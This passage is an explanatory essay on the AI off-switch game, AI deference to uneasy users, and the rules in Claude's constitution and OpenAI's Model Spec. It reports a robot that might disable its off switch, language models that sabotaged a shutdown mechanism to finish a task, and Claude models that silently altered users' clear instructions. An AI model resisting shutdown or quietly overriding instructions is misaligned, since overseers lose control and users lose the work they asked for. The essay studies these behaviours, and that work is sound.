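A robot in the last row would rather act than consult someone who is right 99% of the time. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but its calculation would be the same if it were overconfident.

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot could mistakenly judge a competent adult to be just as unfit to decide. If the assistant wrongly decided that the director was a poor judge of letters, it would stop consulting her and so lose the evidence that could correct its mistake.

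Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is too unsure is easy to stop but bad at choosing which plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### What a stop conveys

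Suppose the director judges perfectly and stops the letter. The assistant can infer that U is below zero, so its estimate of the letter's value falls from 1 to −1.28. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to −0.62. At the 22% error rate, it falls to zero, so her decision no longer gives the assistant a reason to prefer stopping.

The stop does not show which part of the letter was bad. Suppose the letter's value is the sum of two parts, its tone and a suggestion that the donor support another charity instead. The assistant expects each part to be worth 0.5 and is equally unsure about both. After a perfect judge stops the assistant, its estimate of each part falls to −0.64. If only the tone was bad, the assistant has lowered its estimate of a good suggestion by just as much, and if it rewrites one part at random, it will miss the fault half the time.

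The problem is worse when the assistant is confident about the part that is bad. Suppose it is fairly sure about the tone (a standard deviation of 0.63) and much less sure about the suggestion (1.90), which leaves its uncertainty about the whole letter unchanged. The assistant divides the blame for a stop in proportion to each part's variance, so 90% goes to the suggestion. Its estimate for the suggestion drops from 0.5 to −1.55, but its estimate for the tone drops only from 0.5 to 0.27. The assistant deletes the suggestion and keeps the tone, because its estimate for the tone is still positive. If the director stopped the letter because it sounded relieved, the next draft will still sound relieved.

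A second stop would help, since the tone would then be the main remaining explanation. But finding a fault through yes-or-no answers is slow. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so finding one bad paragraph among eight takes about three more answers.

The two parts may also be fine separately, if the tone sounds cold only because the suggestion follows it. It will often be quicker to ask the director where the letter starts to feel wrong.

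### Options a person cannot rank

In the original game, the person either approves the plan or stops it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for people who can do neither. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The person's message is a set of choices she has made, and the robot learns her preferences from them.

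In one example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and a robot estimates how much she would like any amount and how uncertain that estimate is. The robot can then use a new recipe, keep the best one she knows, or propose the new one and let her decide.

Benavoli and colleagues first model her limited rationality as random noise, which again causes mistakes mostly on close calls. They prove that if she makes such mistakes, the robot has reason to let her decide only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never let her decide, unlike robots that tracked their uncertainty.

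Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where each message lowers her utility. A robot that is certain of her preferences then never asks, even if she is a perfect judge. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the robot for sending messages. This is hard advice for a busy person to follow. In the letter example, asking stops being worthwhile once an interruption lowers the director's utility by more than 0.40.

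In a second version, she cannot tell two options apart if their values differ by less than some threshold. If the robot asks her about such a pair, in the model she chooses both. The result is a pair of values, one for each option, each reduced by a penalty for her imprecise answer. Suppose the new recipe is worth 5, the old one is worth 4.8 and the penalty is 0.3. Asking gives the pair 4.7 and 4.5, while using the new recipe gives 5, so a robot that knows these values won't ask.

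A robot that is unsure of the values can use either of two rules to compare the lower and higher expected values of asking with the expected values of acting and doing nothing. Under the stricter rule, asking is best only if its lower expected value is at least as high as those of the other two options. The looser rule requires this only of its higher expected value.

People may also fail to rank options because their values conflict. A December 2025 follow-up by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguishes this from failing to notice a difference. Suppose one draft scores 8 for warmth and 4 for clarity, and another scores 4 and 7. The director should pick the first if warmth gets more than 43% of the weight. If the weight she gives warmth moves above and below that figure from day to day, her choice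 will change with it.

A robot that assumes she judges every option on a single scale will take these reversals for mistakes. Forcing people to choose can make a sensible person look like a poor judge, which gives the robot less reason to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in how developers collect comparisons for training. Suppose instead that she can say she cannot rank the options, and that she keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. If she makes no mistakes, letting her decide is then never clearly worse than the robot's other choices.

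None of these versions quite describes unease. The charity director senses that something is wrong with this letter, perhaps without comparing it to another, and that already counts against it. Modelling her hesitation as a failure to tell two options apart would imply that little was at stake, when the letter might offend the donor. The penalty makes this worse, because it gives the assistant less reason to ask about the letters she hesitates over.

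Some unease is better described as a conflict between values. The director might want the letter to be both warm and clear, but feel that it has to sacrifice one. Keeping the status quo is then a sensible default if delay does no harm. But every version of the game assumes that her preferences exist before it starts. If her preference is still unformed, the robot has no hidden value to estimate yet.

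Unease fits the original game better if we treat it as weak evidence that the plan is bad. Suppose the director feels uneasy about 60% of bad letters and 15% of good ones, the rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's testers. Her unease lowers the letter's expected value from 1 to about −0.10. The assistant should not send the letter, but it has much less reason to abandon it than it would if a perfect judge had said stop. Because the estimate is so close to zero, a little more information could change the decision.

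### Should obedience depend on a calculation?

In all these versions, the robot lets the person decide only if it expects a better result that way. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why it might not.

First, the robot may not value learning. The standard proof that free information is worth having assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it. A robot also cannot always be certain to update correctly, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

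This objection seems weak when the person judges the plan perfectly and her answer is final. Waiting for her answer is then at least as good as acting, whatever the plan turns out to be worth, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to act without asking. The objection matters more when she can err or when the robot decides again after hearing her answer.

Neth's second reason is that the robot may misread the answer. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first raises that to 40.5 if Rob hears every answer correctly, but it becomes worse than booking outright if Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers.

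The person may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
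|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve version 2.0 and stop version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though she is perfectly rational, because she doesn't know what she is approving.

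The assistant can solve this problem by telling her which code it has. She can then approve only the two good combinations, which makes waiting worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But they also show that allowing only limited communication can make it wait less often. The charity director faces a similar problem if the assistant has read the donor's past emails and she has seen only the letter.

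Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness: their robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide alone.

One response, which Benavoli and colleagues propose in their follow-up, is to give the stop command strict priority over the task. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the tasks only to break ties. A large bonus for obeying would not be enough. If obeying were worth 10 and each task 3, a robot with four tasks left would gain more by ignoring the command. Strict priority also removes any reason for the robot to shut itself down when nobody has asked it to.

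Strict priority is a more reliable basis for obedience than uncertainty, at least in theory, because it still works when the robot is confident. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build it into a real system. They also cite experiments in which leading language models of 2025 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Strict priority does not help the robot understand why it was stopped, so an obedient assistant could still repeat the fault in its next draft.

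### Stopping, undoing and continuing slowly

The game assumes that stopping is always worth 0, as if the robot had never started. This is true of an unsent letter but often false once a task is under way. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which is safe to shut down only if a qualified pilot can take over or the system can put itself in a safe state.

Suppose the director's assistant is emailing 400 donors a new date for the fundraising dinner, and she tells it to stop when it has sent 200. If the new date is right, the other 200 donors may come on the wrong day. If the new date is wrong, each further email would give another donor the wrong date.

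Suppose stopping halfway is worth −0.5 and the assistant's belief about the value of finishing is the same as in the letter example. If the director doesn't know that stopping does harm, she will stop the task whenever finishing is worth less than 0, and about 27% of her stops will do more harm than finishing would have. If she does know, she will stop only when finishing is worth less than −0.5, and her stop will be stronger evidence that something is wrong. The assistant should therefore tell her before it starts what harm stopping halfway would do.

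An assistant should not treat a stop as a request to undo, because undoing assumes that the earlier state was better. The assistant can undo file moves if it has kept a copy, but once it has sent emails it can only send a correction, which may confuse people who had the right date. The director may also object only to the latest step, in which case undoing everything would throw away good work.

Continuing slowly makes sense when a person is uneasy but has not said stop. The assistant could send ten emails, show her the replies and give her time to work out what bothers her. This is a poor choice if each step does serious or permanent harm. Once she has said stop, continuing slowly is disobedience, except for any brief steps they agreed in advance were needed to reach a safe state.

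Much of this depends on how the assistant arranges the work before anyone objects. It can leave irreversible steps until last and choose points where stopping would do little harm. For the dinner, it could send the first ten emails to the charity's own trustees, then wait for the director to look at them before writing to the other 390 people.

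## Rules for assistants: Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

How an assistant responds to a user's unease depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. Anthropic's constitution, dated January 21, 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describe at length the behaviour each company wants from its models. Both offer guidance on unclear requests, and parts of it suit a user who can't say what is wrong, although the examples mostly involve people who have asked for something specific.

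### Five things for Claude to weigh

Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, its family of models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good judgment in Claude to giving it strict rules. They list five things for Claude to weigh when someone gives it a task. The last column of the table applies these five things to the charity director's letter.

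| What Claude should weigh | Example in the constitution | The director's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires: the request, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed | She wants a better letter, not a new policy on gifts |
| Final goals: the aims behind the request | A user wants all their code to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them | She wants to refuse the gift and keep the donor's goodwill |
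| Background desiderata: unstated standards | Claude should keep to the programming language already in use | The letter should sound like the charity |
| Autonomy: the person's right to decide | Claude may object to how a user wants a bug fixed, but should try to fix it that way | She decides what to send |
| Wellbeing: the person's long-term interests | A user who fears losing their job over a bug is under stress, which Claude might address | She may be dreading the donor's reaction |

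Background desiderata closely resemble tacit preferences, because Askell and colleagues include standards that a user might not mention even if asked about their final goals. This gives Claude good reason to look beyond what the director can say. But the definition does not help Claude tell a standard she holds from one it has invented for her, since she has stated neither.

The entry on autonomy in Claude's constitution comes closest to letting people correct Claude without giving a reason. Businesses that build products on Claude may make reasonable product decisions "without requiring justification", and users may make decisions about their own lives. If the director said "don't send it", Claude would not need to know why. The rule is harder to apply if she says "This isn't right", because she hasn't decided anything yet.

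None of the five considerations settles what Claude should do when a person rejects a draft and can't explain why. Askell and colleagues would presumably leave that to Claude's judgment. They concede that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, and they favour clear rules where mistakes are severe. Giving Claude wide latitude over a letter and much less over a company's files therefore seems consistent with their approach.

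### A prediction is not a decision

OpenAI relies more on rules, which it ranks by authority. Users or developers can override some of them, but others are fixed. The October revision groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI wants its models to understand what people want and not just follow their words.

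OpenAI's reason, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and face situations their instructions do not cover. That is a good reason to interpret people generously, but it also gives models more chances to attribute to people wishes they may not have.

In the revised Spec, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should still consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

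That rule prohibits one kind of invented preference almost by definition. It also suits unformed preferences, because the model can give the user information and leave the choice open. The rule is less useful when a user says only "it's not right", because the model then has no particular decision to predict and may not know which information would help.

OpenAI's Model Spec also gives advice on ambiguous instructions. According to Mowshowitz, the model should try to satisfy several readings at once, check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid such mistakes, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, then ask questions as appropriate.

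OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents, added in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. Mowshowitz reports that the latest revision lets users explicitly override the second principle, which covers side effects, and he regrets this change.

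### What an assistant should do with a memory

Memory gives an assistant more evidence to guess from. If the director once chose a short letter and now rejects a long one, her assistant could guess that the length is the problem, though she may have chosen the short one only because she was in a hurry.

Mowshowitz summarises the new Spec's guidance on this as using past context without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy in another conversation asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy.

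This is an easy case, since few people would want a chatbot to announce their pregnancy to colleagues. It supports Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. It would be harder to decide whether a preference for plain prose in business letters should carry over to a wedding speech.

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also asks models to use remembered information silently or naturally where possible. This makes sense for the pregnancy, which might rule out some restaurants without being mentioned. But silent use makes a wrong inference hard to correct. If an assistant silently shortens every letter, the director may sense that her letters have become curt without learning that this is because of a stored guess.

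The Spec is firmer about opinions than about style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, though it could apply the same standard to lasting style preferences as it does to opinions.

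### Do models follow the rules?

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version of the Spec and gave GPT-4o an overall score of 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores cover the full range of the Spec's goals, so they don't show how well a model handles a vague complaint.

In a December 2026 experiment, reported in *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. The instructions were lawful and clear, and AlShikh counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user.

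Claude Opus 5.5 silently changed the instructions on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest rate among them was 13.8%. The two Claude models did worst on legal tasks, where they did this 70.8% of the time.

Claude's constitution permits Claude to object to how a user wants something done, but Claude should then respect the user's wishes. Even if some of the changes improved the documents, Claude could have argued for them openly. If Claude doesn't mention its changes, a manager may not learn that a negotiated deadline is missing from a contract until the other party notices.

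AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes, over four turns of conversation. In about three-quarters of the cases, the models admitted to substituting their own judgment. These admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, much weaker than the altered documents themselves, because language models often give in when pressed.

These users had said what they wanted, so they could check the result against it. Someone who has only said "it's not right" has given no instructions to check against. If a model fills that gap with its own taste, neither the user nor a later auditor may be able to tell.

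### Two people who cannot say what is wrong

A man asks an assistant to write a eulogy for his father's funeral the next day. He mentions that his father ran a bicycle shop, sang badly, and once drove through the night to bring him home from college. The assistant writes 600 words, and the man replies, "it's not right, I don't know why".

An office manager tells an agent to move her company's 12,000 files from client folders into folders by year. When the agent has moved 6,000 of them, she writes, "I don't like where this is going".

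An assistant could respond to either of them in at least five ways.

| Response | Cost for the eulogy | Cost for the files | What it risks inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask why | Seconds, though he has just said he doesn't know | Little if the agent stops first | A reason made up to satisfy the question |
| Guess and rewrite | Minutes of reading, and perhaps the loss of lines he liked | A third filing system on top of two half-finished ones | A whole set of preferences |
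| Show versions that differ in one respect | A minute or more of comparing | A few minutes, if the agent only previews them | A preference for whatever the assistant chose to vary |
| Return to the earlier version | Nothing, but a first draft has no earlier version | Half an hour or more, and the loss of useful work | A wish to undo everything |
| Pause | Time he may not have | Staff must search in two places | Little, unless the assistant treats silence as approval |

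### The eulogy

Asking the man why is a poor first move, because people often give sincere but false reasons when asked. He might say the eulogy is too long, a common complaint about speeches, and then get a shorter draft that is still wrong.

Rewriting on a guess could do more harm. Suppose the assistant decides the draft is too solemn and adds three jokes. The man is tired, sees that the draft is different, and accepts it. He may then tell jokes at the funeral that he would never have chosen.

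Versions that differ in one respect are more promising, provided they are short. At 240 words a minute, he would need seven and a half minutes to read three whole eulogies, but only 75 seconds to read three new openings of 100 words each. One could admit that his father was late for everything, another could speak to his father directly, and a third could describe the drive home without any praise. If he prefers the one about lateness, the draft may have made his father sound too perfect.

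Because the assistant picks what to vary, this method may steer him towards speaking to his father when he had never thought of doing so. The method can also miss a fault that takes two changes together to fix. The bad singing might be funny only after a less solemn opening, and then neither change would seem to help by itself.

Perhaps no eulogy would feel right to him the day before his father's funeral, and the draft may not be at fault. Under the constitution's advice on wellbeing, Claude is supposed to notice stress and consider whether to address it. An assistant could mention that grief may be the problem, but telling him that it is would present another guess about him as a fact.

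A sensible assistant would admit that it doesn't know what is wrong either. It would ask him to read the draft aloud and stop at the first line he can't imagine saying, and would then offer a few alternatives to that line. If nothing stands out, it could show him the three openings or suggest that he come back to the draft in an hour. It should keep the original easy to find.

### The half-moved files

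The agent should stop moving files before it asks the manager anything. If it keeps moving 200 files a minute while she takes five minutes to explain, it will move another 1,000 in a way she dislikes. Waiting for her judgment is worthwhile because the agent is unsure what she wants.

A narrow reading of OpenAI's rules might let the assistant continue. Under the October 2025 version, an instruction stops applying if a later one from the same person contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. "I don't like where this is going" is arguably not an instruction, so the order to move the files would still apply. The principle about an agreed scope leads to a better result. A consultant who heard this from a client would check whether the agreement still held before billing another day's work.

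The agent should pause at a point where every file is in exactly one place, and give staff a searchable list of the files it has moved. Returning everything to the client folders would take another half hour at the same speed. It could also confuse staff again, since some may have started using the new folders. If the manager objects only to the folder names, that work would be wasted.

Some effects of the move may be irreversible. Files often take on the access rights of the folder they move to, so a payroll spreadsheet could have become visible to the whole company. Anyone who had seen the salaries would still know them after the file was moved back. The agent should check for such problems immediately, whether or not they are what bothers the manager.

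It can then show her how the same 20 files would look arranged by year, by client, and by client with yearly subfolders, without moving any of them. Seeing her own files may help her form a view about an arrangement she had never pictured. She should also be able to reject all three. She may not want anything moved now, because the auditors are coming on Monday and need to find things where they left them.

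The agent works for the company as well as for her. If she chooses client folders, her decision applies to this project. It doesn't show that other staff prefer them, so the agent shouldn't reorganise the sales team's files to match.

### The cost of asking too much

Repeated questions can wear out a person who has little to say. Claude's constitution warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An assistant that responds to every doubt with another question is not very helpful.

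People in the GATE study generally didn't mind being interviewed, but they had agreed to answer questions about their preferences. In the CoShop benchmark, GPT-5.2 tended to ask shoppers to confirm what they had already said, and a real customer might be less patient with that.

OpenAI's product changes offer a little more evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on phrases like "If you want…", which often introduce an offer of more help. The same month, it let GPT-5.4 Thinking show a plan before its answer so users could redirect it while it worked. OpenAI presented this as a way to get the right result in fewer turns. The release notes include no measurements, but showing a plan is a good idea for uneasy users because they can object early without having to answer a question.

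A rough calculation shows when another question is worth asking. Suppose that showing the man three openings would expose the fault half the time. The assistant could ask a question first, but there is a 10% chance that he will give up in annoyance and use the eulogy as it is. If the question itself exposes the fault with probability p, and the assistant shows him the openings whenever it doesn't, the chance of success is

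0.9 × [p + (1 − p) × 0.5]

This is better than 50% only if p is above 11%. If he is twice as likely to give up, p must be above 25%. "Why?" might not reach that threshold, because he has already said he doesn't know, but "Which line would you not say?" might easily reach it. Three useless questions in a row, each with a 10% chance of losing him, would cut the chance of success from 50% to 36%.

### Safeguards against inventing preferences

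The following four safeguards are inferences from the two scenarios and the evidence on how people judge and explain. Neither document contains them in this form.

An assistant should label its guesses as guesses. "I've made it less formal, which may not be what was bothering you" takes a few seconds to read and gives the man a clear chance to disagree. The assistant should also keep the label in its memory, so that it does not later treat the guess as something he said. This requires an exception to using context without mentioning it, at least when a remembered guess noticeably changes the result.

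Every set of options should include "none of these". Suppose the three openings cover the real fault 60% of the time. If the man has to choose one, then 40% of the time he will pick an opening for some unrelated reason, and the assistant may mistake his choice for an explanation of the fault. If he can answer "none of these", the assistant learns that it should look elsewhere. Some people will choose it just to finish sooner, but that is better than recording a preference they don't have.

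Reversible steps should come before irreversible ones. OpenAI already asks this of agents, and it matters more when people are uneasy, because nobody yet knows what needs fixing. The agent can preview a folder structure before moving files, and the assistant can save the first eulogy before changing it. But even reversible steps can waste people's time, as when staff find their files in a new place three times in one morning.

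Finally, an assistant should not store a lasting preference after a single reaction. Suppose 10% of users generally prefer plain writing and choose the plainer of two drafts 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 40% of the time for reasons specific to the task. After the man picks the plainer opening, there is only a 20% chance that he generally prefers plain writing. If he makes the same choice on three separate tasks, the chance is 56%, and after five it is 86%.

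Three choices about the same eulogy would not count as three separate tasks, because his father's character or the mood of that evening could explain them all. The assistant could store what happened, such as "chose the plainer opening for his father's eulogy", without claiming anything about his taste. It could also ask him whether to remember the choice. If he says outright that he always wants plain writing, it doesn't need to wait for five examples.

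These safeguards make an assistant slower to adapt. A user with stable tastes will have to correct it a few more times, and some will find that irritating. The delay seems acceptable, since that user can state a preference at any time, while someone with an invented preference in their profile may not know it is there.

### Acting on what people would want

A much bolder approach would let an AI act on its predictions of what people would want under better conditions. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for a future superintelligent AI and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

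Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. They decide to take box A, though in a clear sense they want box B. He calls this kind of wanting their volition.

He was not designing an office assistant, but the idea appeals for someone like the man with the eulogy because it does not require the man to explain, rate or compare anything. If the man had a month to think about his father and could hear 50 other eulogies, he might know exactly what was wrong with this one. An AI that could predict what he would conclude would spare him work he has no time to do before tomorrow.

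Respecting only what people say can also leave them stuck with their mistakes. A friend who knew the diamond was not in box A would be unlikely to hand over that box without saying so. The argument is stronger for humanity as a whole. If a powerful AI had fixed its goals to the values of an earlier century, it might have preserved slavery. Extrapolation is meant to leave room for moral growth that nobody living can yet describe.

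As a precaution, Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should require less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes than bringing it about. This works well for unease, because people's doubts can count before anyone has settled on an alternative.

The main objection is that nobody can check the prediction the way they could open box B and look for the diamond, because nobody can meet the version of the man who had another month to think. If he wept at the predicted eulogy and called it perfect, that would show that it moved him, but another eulogy might have moved him as much. His view might also have depended on whether he first read his father's letters or talked to his sister. In that case, "what he would want if he knew more" may not have a single answer.

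Yudkowsky considered having someone look at the predicted outcome for humanity as a whole and veto it if it was terrible. That could catch an obvious disaster. But people who knew more might endorse a future that looks alarming today, so the person with the veto might be as uneasy about a correct prediction as about a bad one. They would be in much the same position as the charity director, with far more at stake.

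Researchers could test predictions about shorter periods of reflection. An assistant could record which draft it expects the man to prefer after a night's sleep and a talk with his sister, keep the prediction hidden, and compare it with his choice the next day. Repeating this with many people would show whether the assistant predicts better than a simple rule such as "they will keep the first draft". Success would justify some trust in similar cases. It would provide little evidence about predictions that assume years of reflection, because nobody could observe the outcome.

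The Spec's approach to the angry email uses such predictions more modestly, to help the assistant decide what to bring to the user's attention. The user still decides what to do. If the assistant predicts that the man will regret leaving his sister out of the eulogy, it can ask whether he meant to.
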